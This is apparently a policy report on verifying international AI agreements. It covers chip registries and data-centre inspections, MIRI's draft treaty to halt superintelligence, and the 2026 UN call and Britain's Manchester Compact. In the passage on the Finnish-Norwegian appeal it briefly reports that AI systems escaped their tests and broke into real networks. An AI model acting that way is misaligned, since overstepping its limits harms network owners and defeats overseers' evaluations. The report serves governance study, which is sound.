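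Suppose each of three checks would miss a false report one time in five. If they fail independently, all three will miss it only one time in 125. If a single government controls all three and wants to deceive, the second and third add no protection. More paperwork from the same country cannot solve this problem, so a treaty partner needs at least some evidence from outside the other state's control.

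The expected opponent is also far stronger. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume a state that might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. They want verification to make a secret violation enormously harder, for example by stretching a forbidden training run to more than 100 times its normal length. A much smaller delay would deter a company trying to save on compliance costs.

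*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that a protected chip is good enough against companies and criminal groups if tampering costs more than obeying the rules. No chip can be made completely secure against a state that owns it and has specialised laboratories, so the realistic aim is for tampering to leave traces that an inspector can find later. The IAEA's seals work the same way.

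Secrecy also makes audits between rival states harder than domestic ones. A domestic regulator can examine a company's model while keeping its test questions private. Between rival states, one side wants to hide its model and the other its tests, so both must trust the equipment that runs the tests on the model. Harack and colleagues see this as a serious obstacle to new monitoring features built into AI chips, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it. They are more hopeful about separate devices attached to a data centre's network. These can use older, simpler technology that both sides can inspect, and engineers might design and build them within months.

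*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did the declared training runs happen as described? Do the models pass the agreed tests? Is all the computing in known data centres accounted for? Are there any hidden data centres? A treaty partner has to answer all four, but a national regulator can usually concentrate on the first three because a company would struggle to hide a huge building and its power supply from its own government.

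A verification regime is only as strong as its weakest check, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the state would build a hidden data centre and face a 30 per cent chance of detection. A second, independent method of finding hidden sites, also 30 per cent effective, would raise that chance to 51 per cent, but better checks on declared sites would not change it.

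### Which checks are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks that could each help with all four questions. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The human layers could start soonest, while the technical ones need substantial research before a state could rely on them to check another state.

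In the table below, the readiness of the hardware and data-centre checks largely follows *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 mechanisms.

| Check | Value to a domestic regulator | Value to a rival government | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | High | Low, because the other state can control the source | Now |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | High | Low | Near-term |
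| Inspection of declared data centres | High | High, if foreign inspectors take part | Now |
| Registry of advanced chips | High | High, if outsiders can compare it with factory output | Near-term |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Uncertain, because the state may punish its critics | Now |
| National intelligence | Low | High, especially for hidden sites | Now |
| Meters built into chips | High | High, if both sides trust the chips | Needs research |
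| Tests in a jointly controlled data centre | Low | High | Needs research |

A monitoring tool can be ready for use by a national regulator but not for verifying a treaty. Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity has reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. A regulator working with a cooperative cloud company could use it today. But nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to deceive it, as a treaty partner would have to assume the other side is doing. Power readings alone are less precise, because weather simulations also draw a lot of electricity, and no published study reports how often they would cause a false alarm.

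Physical inspection is the best candidate for doing both jobs now. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech version in which states declare their data centres and the number of AI chips in each. Inspectors then check that a random sample of those chips is present, and cameras are used to detect removals between visits. If governments are willing to grant inspectors access, that access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. The initial count would have a large gap because millions of AI chips are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally. New chips would be easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

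Chips that report their own location could reduce the need for visits. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected a version secure enough for a treaty to be at least two years away. Those two years have passed, and in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed strongly tamper-resistant versions among the mechanisms that need research. A simpler software version is much closer to being ready. It measures how long a chip takes to answer signals from servers in known places, and might cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. This version would suit an export-control office better than a treaty between rivals.

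Built-in meters that count a chip's operations would measure exactly what a compute treaty limits, but they would be among the slowest options to deploy. The taxonomy cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough data centres have the new chips. If manufacturers started today, meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart think a secure device fitted next to existing chips could be faster, taking one to two years to develop and about a year to produce and install. Someone would still have to find the chips first, which is another reason to begin with a registry.

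Whistleblowing requires no new technology and could reveal a hidden project that meters would not record. The success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large training project needs many staff, but a military laboratory may select its staff carefully, and they may face prison for talking. Inspectors should therefore welcome whistleblower reports but not rely on receiving them.

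Governments can also make later inspections easier to accept. Harack and colleagues suggest that states avoid building AI data centres beside sensitive military equipment, so that a future inspector can visit a data centre without seeing the equipment. This precaution costs little if planners consider it early.

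## A proposal for an international body that approves or forbids training

Under most of the proposals so far, a national regulator decides whether a training run may start, and an international body checks the regulator. Researchers at MIRI have drafted an agreement that gives the decision to international inspectors instead. The agreement would ban large training runs everywhere and require international approval for medium-sized ones. Its aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

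The draft exists in two versions. One, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, which also argues for a halt. Both versions set the same limits on training and chips, but they put different governments in charge.

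### What the draft forbids

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The state reports it in advance and international staff must approve it |
| Below 10²² | Free |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned above 10²³ |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. About 320 H100s could reach this limit in 90 days, so the ban would affect many companies besides the leading developers. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above this limit. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily. The MIRI paper sets the limit this low partly because better methods keep making models more capable at the same compute.

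A limit on unmonitored chips supports the limit on training. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared site under monitoring. On the paper's fairly optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so someone with a small private cluster could evade the reporting rule quite easily. Breaking the ban would take the same cluster about two years, because it would have to perform 10²⁴ operations.

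Suppose a French company wants to train a model with 10²³ operations. Under the November paper, France sends the international technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then both approve the run in writing. The company may use only training methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, and can order a pause if it finds worrying abilities.

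The French regulator has no vote on whether the run goes ahead, so this is the plainest form of substitution. Either inspector can refuse, and the text does not require a reason. The company cannot appeal, though France could open a dispute. As under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a rival government could hold up the run. In the web draft, an international agency reviews the run, which is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that period any number of times, but a government may appeal against excessive delay.

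Both versions allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ operations. They also treat any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended.

### What a state would do at home and owe abroad

| Subject | At home, the state | Abroad, the state |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Bans runs above the limit and stops any it discovers | Reports medium-sized runs and pauses them on order |
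| Chips | Finds every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and brings it into a declared site within 120 days | Files a register, updates it every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving chips |
| Access | Makes owners admit inspectors | Accepts constant monitoring of declared sites and opens a suspected site within 24 hours |
| Research | Sets up an agency and penalises forbidden work | Helps international staff interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations |
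| Whistleblowers | Outlaws retaliation and cancels contracts that silence staff | Offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families |
| Exports | Controls sales of chips and chipmaking equipment | Normally refuses both to countries outside the agreement |
| Breach | Punishes companies and individuals | Accepts extra monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions or, as a last resort, attack |

If monitors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch the chips off. The rule also covers military data centres, although sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. It is unclear whether any defence ministry would accept this.

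Even here, national officials would do most of the work. Satellites can spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but a cluster of 100 fits in an ordinary building. The MIRI paper proposes finding small clusters through compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians, payments to owners who come forward, and undercover operations against smugglers. Foreign inspectors could examine some of the sales records, but they could hardly run undercover operations in another country. The paper estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so Chinese police would have many chips to find.

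The timetable looks too short. The agreement gives states 120 days to consolidate all clusters above the limit, yet an appendix to the same paper schedules the registration of 100-chip clusters by day 100 and of 16-chip clusters only in the second year. An honest government would probably miss the deadline, and its rivals could not easily tell whether it was running late or hiding clusters.

The agreement would also create work for national courts and parliaments. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. If the American government took the chips, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay compensation. If the owner of an undeclared building refused entry, officials would need a warrant, and the 24-hour limit would leave a judge little time to consider it. The agreement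 sets no criminal penalties for forbidden research, so each parliament would have to write its own offences.

### Two versions of who decides

| | Web draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first, possibly others later |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority, with no vetoes | By consensus |
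| Challenge inspection | A majority of the council approves it | Every council member approves it |
| Changes to the main text | Any member state can block them | The council makes them alone |
| Details of declared runs | The agency keeps them confidential unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares them with the United States and China |
| Who pays | All member states | Council members |

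The web draft gives smaller countries real influence, because each has one vote in a conference that sets overall policy and each can block an amendment. But a majority of the council can lower the training limit or widen the list of restricted research, and countries not on the council would have to comply. The United States and China would give up more control. The other council members could send inspectors into an American data centre over Washington's objection, which the US Senate would be very unlikely to accept.

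The November paper is more realistic about the two leading powers, but it offers other states much less. They consent once, when they join. After that, the United States and China can rewrite those states' obligations, and a government that dislikes the result can only leave. A treaty may lawfully contain such a rule, but a parliament that ratified it would be accepting duties it could not foresee. The paper acknowledges that militarily and economically powerful states will join only if the agreement suits their interests, and it leaves room for more council seats. A country with serious AI ambitions, such as France or India, would probably want a seat before signing.

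Requiring consensus also weakens the checks on the two countries that matter most, because China could veto a challenge inspection in China and the United States could veto one in America. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an accused state has no vote on whether to stop the inspection. The MIRI paper partly makes up for this by keeping inspectors at declared sites and letting the two powers run their own intelligence operations, with a ban on interfering with each other's satellites. But challenge inspections are meant for cases like a secret data centre, and the suspected state could still refuse one. Adding a sentence that excludes the accused state from the vote could fix this.

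### Changing the limits, settling disputes and leaving

The head of the technical staff can change a training threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, for example by lowering the threshold for banned training from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the web draft, the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus and then votes. In the paper, either the United States or China could let the cut expire. This process is much faster than amending most treaties, but it could make a company's half-finished training run illegal overnight.

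A state that suspects another of cheating first asks it for an explanation. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the council can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These range from sabotage by hackers to air strikes on data centres. Neither version provides for a court.

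A state may also take such action without the council's prior approval if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, though it should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. It must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over. The other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards, but under the paper's consensus rule the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

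The draft bases the use of force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies to armed attacks, and few lawyers would count a training run as one. Members could perhaps agree among themselves to tolerate such strikes. But a country that never joined, which is the most likely target, would keep its protection under the Charter.

The terms for leaving would be severe. A state must give 12 months' notice and cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. During that year it has to hand over or disable every cluster above the limit, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, it could still face attack. The terms are this strict because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it is hard to imagine the United States dismantling its AI industry before leaving, and other states would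 struggle to make it do so.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal for an agreement with a similar training limit. Finke bases this figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. A short notice period makes joining less frightening, but it also lets a country that cheats leave sooner. The two proposals differ mainly in the weight given to each of these dangers.

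The agreement has no end date. The MIRI paper suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Other conditions might include strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI further. Finke instead proposes a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. A fixed period would give governments a date to plan around, though developers could spend the final year preparing to race.

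### The argument for a halt

The MIRI researchers' case depends on six premises:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and could succeed soon.
2. Nobody knows how to make it safe, and even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable.
3. Nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, so the limit has to be low and come early.
4. One country cannot solve the problem by stopping alone. An American pause might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause a couple of years before someone else did.
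5. Rival states will not take each other's word, but they can count chips and monitor their use.
6. Better algorithms would gradually defeat a limit on computing power, so some research has to stop as well.

They conclude that the United States and China should lead a worldwide halt, for decades if necessary.

The proposal depends most on the second premise. This premise is also why the paper rejects licensing by national regulators, since a regulator cannot certify as safe something that nobody knows how to make safe. As evidence of the danger, the paper cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. The survey shows that the fear is common among experts, but it cannot establish the true odds. The paper acknowledges that it does not fully defend its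 view of how hard alignment is. A reader who thinks the risk is closer to one in a thousand could accept the other five premises and still prefer a much milder treaty.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) identifies a gap in the book's version of the argument. Even if superintelligence would be catastrophic, it does not follow that a treaty is the best remedy or that governments must adopt one now. The MIRI paper does give reasons for urgency: chips are spreading, states may start building secret data centres, and once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must control its use as well as its training. These are good reasons to start tracking chips early, but weaker reasons to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations immediately, because governments could count the chips first and set the limit later.

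The paper describes a staged route. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and exchange some information, then notify each other before major training runs, and only later adopt binding limits. National regulators would handle most of the early stages, so even governments that eventually want substitution could start with integration.

### Objections and replies

A state that joined would give up some sovereignty, because it would need foreign permission for a medium-sized training run and would have inspectors permanently in its data centres. Finke argues that a government's view of AI may change quickly, and that an agreement which leaves it too little freedom makes a violation more likely. The MIRI researchers reply that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that their draft centralises only what is necessary. This reply will persuade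 governments that already fear extinction. Finke similarly argues that fear of nuclear war in the 1960s led states to accept inspections they would otherwise have found intolerable. A government that does not fear extinction from AI would see heavy restrictions and no obvious benefit.

The draft would concentrate power in governments by giving them lists of chips and researchers and reasons to watch both. The MIRI paper admits that officials could abuse these powers but argues that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps between one and ten people by its estimate, could dominate everyone else. That is a fair answer to someone worried about AI companies, but a much weaker one to a citizen of a third country, who would exchange a possible future monopoly for an actual one shared by the United States and China. More council seats would help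 but would slow decisions. An independent court would also help, but neither draft includes one.

**Lost benefits.** A halt would give up whatever better general-purpose models could contribute to medicine, science and the economy. The draft reduces this loss by allowing specialised AI and the use of existing models. The researchers concede that real losses would remain, and that the United States would also lose its technological lead. They think avoiding extinction is worth these losses, so this objection too depends on the size of the risk.

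**Freedom of research.** The researchers call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no alternative. Their web draft restricts any improvement in the methods behind frontier models, and all research into AI other than machine learning. Their November paper restricts only work that would materially advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and it expressly permits research on particular applications. The narrower rule is easier to defend but harder to apply, since a more efficient way to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one.

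American courts might not allow either version. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing algorithms would raise the same question for many more people.

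The research ban is also the hardest part to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored, so a great deal of forbidden research could run on chips nobody inspects. Testing an idea at full scale takes more computing power and is easier to notice. Scher also guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier AI research to 1–10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

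Scher lists 28 possible checks and considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising for finding hidden projects. For known laboratories, automated code review could flag forbidden work without showing inspectors the rest. The list also includes lie detectors, undercover recruitment and monitoring software on researchers' computers. Scher warns that bad actors could use some of these for political repression. Authoritarian states already inclined to do so could cite the agreement as justification.

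**Falling compute needs.** The MIRI paper cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If research continued at that pace, the ban would have to fall with it:

| Years after the agreement | Training limit with the same effect as 10²⁴ today | Cluster with the same effect as 16 H100s today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
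| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |

By the third year, inspectors would have to look for single chips, and soon afterwards for home computers. The researchers propose restricting research because they do not want anyone to monitor home computers. The arithmetic is the best argument for the research ban, but it also shows how much the agreement depends on that ban working. If the ban only halved the rate of progress, with computing needs falling threefold every two years, inspectors would reach the single-chip stage after about five years instead of two and a half, still far short of the decades the researchers may want.

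More chips would make cheating harder to catch in time, even if algorithms did not improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which both sides obey the rules but computing power keeps growing. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader's frozen models. After two years it would need fewer than six, so inspectors would have less than half as long to detect the work. The November paper would let the council cap yearly chip production, which would slow this down, but the web draft has no such cap.

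AI systems that do research themselves are a further threat. The MIRI paper judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much on their own, so its proposal would let people keep running them. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Inspectors would then have to check both whether anyone is training new models and what existing models are working on. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, because a hidden group with a capable model might need hardly any human researchers.

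*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that a ban may drive development underground or offshore. The draft would counter this by denying chips to countries outside the agreement. That approach has the same weakness as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, so the United States and China would have to want the halt themselves. The MIRI researchers admit that neither government does yet. Public opinion is more favourable, at least in America. Polling cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) found that 64 per cent of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, though people who agree with that statement in a poll may not accept Chinese inspectors on American soil.

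### One project with exclusive rights

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Everyone outside the facility would have to keep training runs below a limit, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations. Member governments would make cloud companies block larger runs, and would share in the scientific and economic benefits of the facility's work.

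The MIRI draft would stop the most advanced development everywhere, while MAGIC would continue it at a single facility, slowly and with safety first. This answers part of the objection about lost benefits but makes the objection about power much stronger, because whoever controlled the facility would control the only advanced AI in the world. Hausenloy and colleagues also recognise a conflict between including many countries and keeping secrets. They suggest that many states could join the ban while few take part in the most sensitive research, but the other states would then have to trust those few.

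*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) adds a middle tier between small, unregulated runs and forbidden ones. A company in that tier would have to convince a national regulator certified by MAGIC that its model was safe enough. MAGIC would thus replace national regulators only for the largest runs.

Miotti also wants governments to be able to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use in an emergency, and to practise doing so. In one proposed drill, officials would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. A country could adopt this part of the proposal without a treaty or a shared laboratory.

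## The 2026 call for a United Nations institution and Britain's Manchester Compact

Governments' AI proposals are much vaguer than the ones with precise limits and inspection rules, which researchers wrote. In September 2026, 22 leaders asked UN members to consider an institution for advanced AI, and in November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, outlined an agreement for the G20, the group of large economies. The United States rejects global control of AI, and China has proposed a world organisation of its own. None of these proposals has yet created a legal duty for any government or company.

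### What the 22 leaders asked for

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal at the United Nations on 21 September, after a summer in which AI systems had escaped their tests and broken into real networks. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

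- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory" testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

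The call's use of the word "mandatory" is odd, because a company can promise to test its models but it takes a law to make testing mandatory, and the leaders do not ask any government to pass one. A prime minister who endorsed the call could meet all its requests by sending officials to a few meetings on standards.

"Enable verification" is also a weak commitment, because an institution could meet it by employing inspectors or merely by approving measuring equipment for states that want to check each other. Some news coverage made the idea sound firmer. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, for example, describes a body that sets binding standards and carries out checks, neither of which is in the text. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), so he may well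 have inspectors in mind.

The thresholds would need the most work. If the institution set one at the ability to carry out a major cyberattack without human help, and a company's testers found this ability in an unreleased model, states would meet. But nothing in the call obliges the company to tell its government, the government to tell the institution, or anyone to delay the release while the states talk. A compute threshold gives earlier warning, because testers can find a dangerous ability only in a model that already exists. A treaty based on the call would need a deadline for notification and a rule that the developer can't release the model until the meeting is over.

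### Who signed, and what they could do now

The 22 endorsers come from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch. Russia is not on the list either, so the call began without any permanent member of the UN Security Council.

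The UN General Assembly could still set up an institution, since no country has a veto there. Secretary-General António Guterres has welcomed the idea (WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026)). But the institution's inspectors would need permission to enter an American or Chinese data centre. The endorsers also have little control over chips. Of the five places the chip supply chain mainly depends on, only the Netherlands signed.

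Some endorsers could quickly show that they are serious by ratifying the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which in October was still four ratifications short of taking effect. Norway, Iceland, Moldova and Canada have signed the convention, and their leaders endorsed the September call. Ratification by those four would bring it into force. The convention has no inspectors, so it would not deliver what the call describes, but it would turn some general promises into law.

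AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the approach is too slow. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told reporters that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate and that companies can continue undisturbed in the meantime. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer intrusion, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

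This is a good argument about companies. The European Commission has yet to announce a fine for any model developer. But only very large developers could face the fines Spielkamp has in mind, because the AI Act's maximum is 3 per cent of turnover, and a fine of €1 billion would therefore require a turnover above about €33 billion. Stricter enforcement in Brussels also would not help anyone find out what a foreign defence ministry was training. Governments can enforce existing law while they negotiate, so the objection is really to using the negotiations as an excuse for not enforcing it.

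### What the Manchester Compact would contain

Burnham did not sign the call. A day after its launch, he told the General Assembly that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice, according to the summary of his speech in ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026).

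That would be integration, with national regulators working under common standards. The financial precedent also included a body to monitor compliance, which Burnham's plan so far lacks. In 2009 the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board, which reviews whether its members have adopted the reforms they agreed to. The board cannot force a country to comply, but a government that does nothing has to explain itself to the other members.

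Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

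| Subject | September call | Manchester Compact, as outlined |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies test before release and give evaluators access | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Developers report them quickly |
| Common standards | Governments coordinate them, and a UN institution might set them | Britain's AI Security Institute proposes them and the G20 discusses them |
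| Checks on governments | A UN institution might "enable verification" | None |
| New institution | UN members explore one | None |

According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham's principles include "independent verification". In the British outline, this means checking companies, not governments. The compact, as it stands, is therefore a plan for similar national rules, without declarations by states or inspectors to check them.

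Almost any government could sign up to the four guardrails, because nobody objects to the aim of AI that does what people want. Their effect will depend on the technical detail. The AI Security Institute has promised to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The important details to look for in them are a right of access for evaluators, a deadline for reporting incidents, and a list of what governments themselves must do.

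Britain is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries. The offer resembles the monitoring service in the jurisdictional certification proposal. It is probably the most useful part of the plan for a country like Kenya, and it can start before a summit.

The rest must wait for the G20 summit in Manchester. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives the dates as 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after Burnham's announcement. If parliaments then had to pass laws to carry out the compact, few would take effect before 2028. That looks slow given the institute's letter to Burnham, which said it believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI abilities could outrun people's ability to control them on the present course. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much stronger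 systems. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait until the summit to act.

### Agreement first or a British law first

Asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Labour's election manifesto had promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that no bill had appeared. There is still no timetable for one.

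Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants AI legislation now. Its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls the present rules patchy and confused, and its chair, Alex Sobel, wants a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. In its reply of 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators.

The government has a reasonable case for seeking common international principles before legislating. Frontier developers sell the same model in many countries, and common principles would spare them from following different rules in each. A British law would also have little power over a training run in Texas. If Britain defined a frontier model now and the G20 later chose another definition, Parliament would have to change the law and companies would have to change their procedures.

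The committee's best argument is that British officials currently have no power to do what the compact describes. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that regulators cannot test a model before its release or block one they consider too dangerous. Developers work with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. Anthropic gave the institute its Mythos model in April, but by September it had reportedly withheld its latest model (The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*). If that report is right, Britain could not secure an independent check of that model, even though it is asking the G20 to guarantee such checks.

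A second committee, which covers business and science, reached a similar conclusion. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes the committee's proposal for a regulator separate from the institute. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, block a release, or suspend a service. The committee had heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

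The power to pause training would matter most for a treaty that limits training runs, and neither the American state laws nor the EU's AI Act clearly provides it. Britain would have this power before countries agreed on a limit.

Both committees also support international agreements, so they disagree with Burnham only about the order. Britain's experience with chemical weapons suggests a compromise. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, after states had settled the convention's text but before it took effect the next year. An AI bill could likewise come in two stages. Parliament could now grant the powers to demand information, examine models and halt dangerous work. These would be useful under almost any international agreement, so waiting for the principles would gain very little. Ministers could set thresholds and reporting formats by secondary legislation once the G20 had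 discussed them.

A cybersecurity bill already before Parliament would bring data centres under regulation and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A regulator that knows which data centres exist has a small part of what it needs for a national declaration. But the bill is about attacks on these sites, and officials would not learn from it what the chips inside were computing. Burnham concedes that the bill doesn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

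### American refusal

The G20 is an awkward place to seek stronger oversight because in September, under the American presidency, it endorsed the Carolina Principles, which discourage countries from creating new AI regulators. Both British committees want a new regulator, while the government prefers to use existing ones, which is consistent with the principles. The principles don't bind Parliament, but any G20 member that dislikes Burnham's plan can quote them against it.

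President Trump has rejected global control of AI at the United Nations. In a September post quoted in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The United States will not consent to an international body with inspectors while that remains its policy.

A modest compact might still win the American signature. The White House accord of 29 September already includes outside audits, which are close to Burnham's third guardrail. Washington could accept a G20 text that asked developers to do what the American companies had already promised. Spreading the American arrangement to other countries would have some value, but the agreement would add no duty for the companies that matter most. If Burnham asks for more, such as a legal right of access for foreign experts, he will probably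 lose the American signature.

### China's organisation and the French declaration

China has supported an international institution for longer than most of the September endorsers have. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 backed talks within the UN on creating one and called for a testing system based on levels of risk. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. The third request in the September call is fairly close to China's 2023 position, but China was not among the first endorsers.

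Beijing has offered much less on verification. The 2023 initiative emphasises national sovereignty and contains no procedure for outsiders to check a state's conduct, and Li's proposal was for cooperation on development and governance. Neither commits China to declare a data centre or admit an inspector. Chinese researchers have gone further than their government, and some helped to write the November paper on US-China verification. Their work shows that the subject is open for discussion in China, though it does not commit any official.

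Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker" between the powers. China may be sceptical, because he used the same visit to New York to announce a partnership between the British and American defence ministries on military AI. Britain could still host useful talks, but a country that develops military AI with one side would be a poor choice to run the inspections.

France, also absent from the September list, led its own declaration in November. Like the September call and the Carolina Principles, the declaration is a political text, not a treaty, so a government that ignored it would break no international law. Having several overlapping texts with different signatories also makes it easier for a government to pick the least demanding one.

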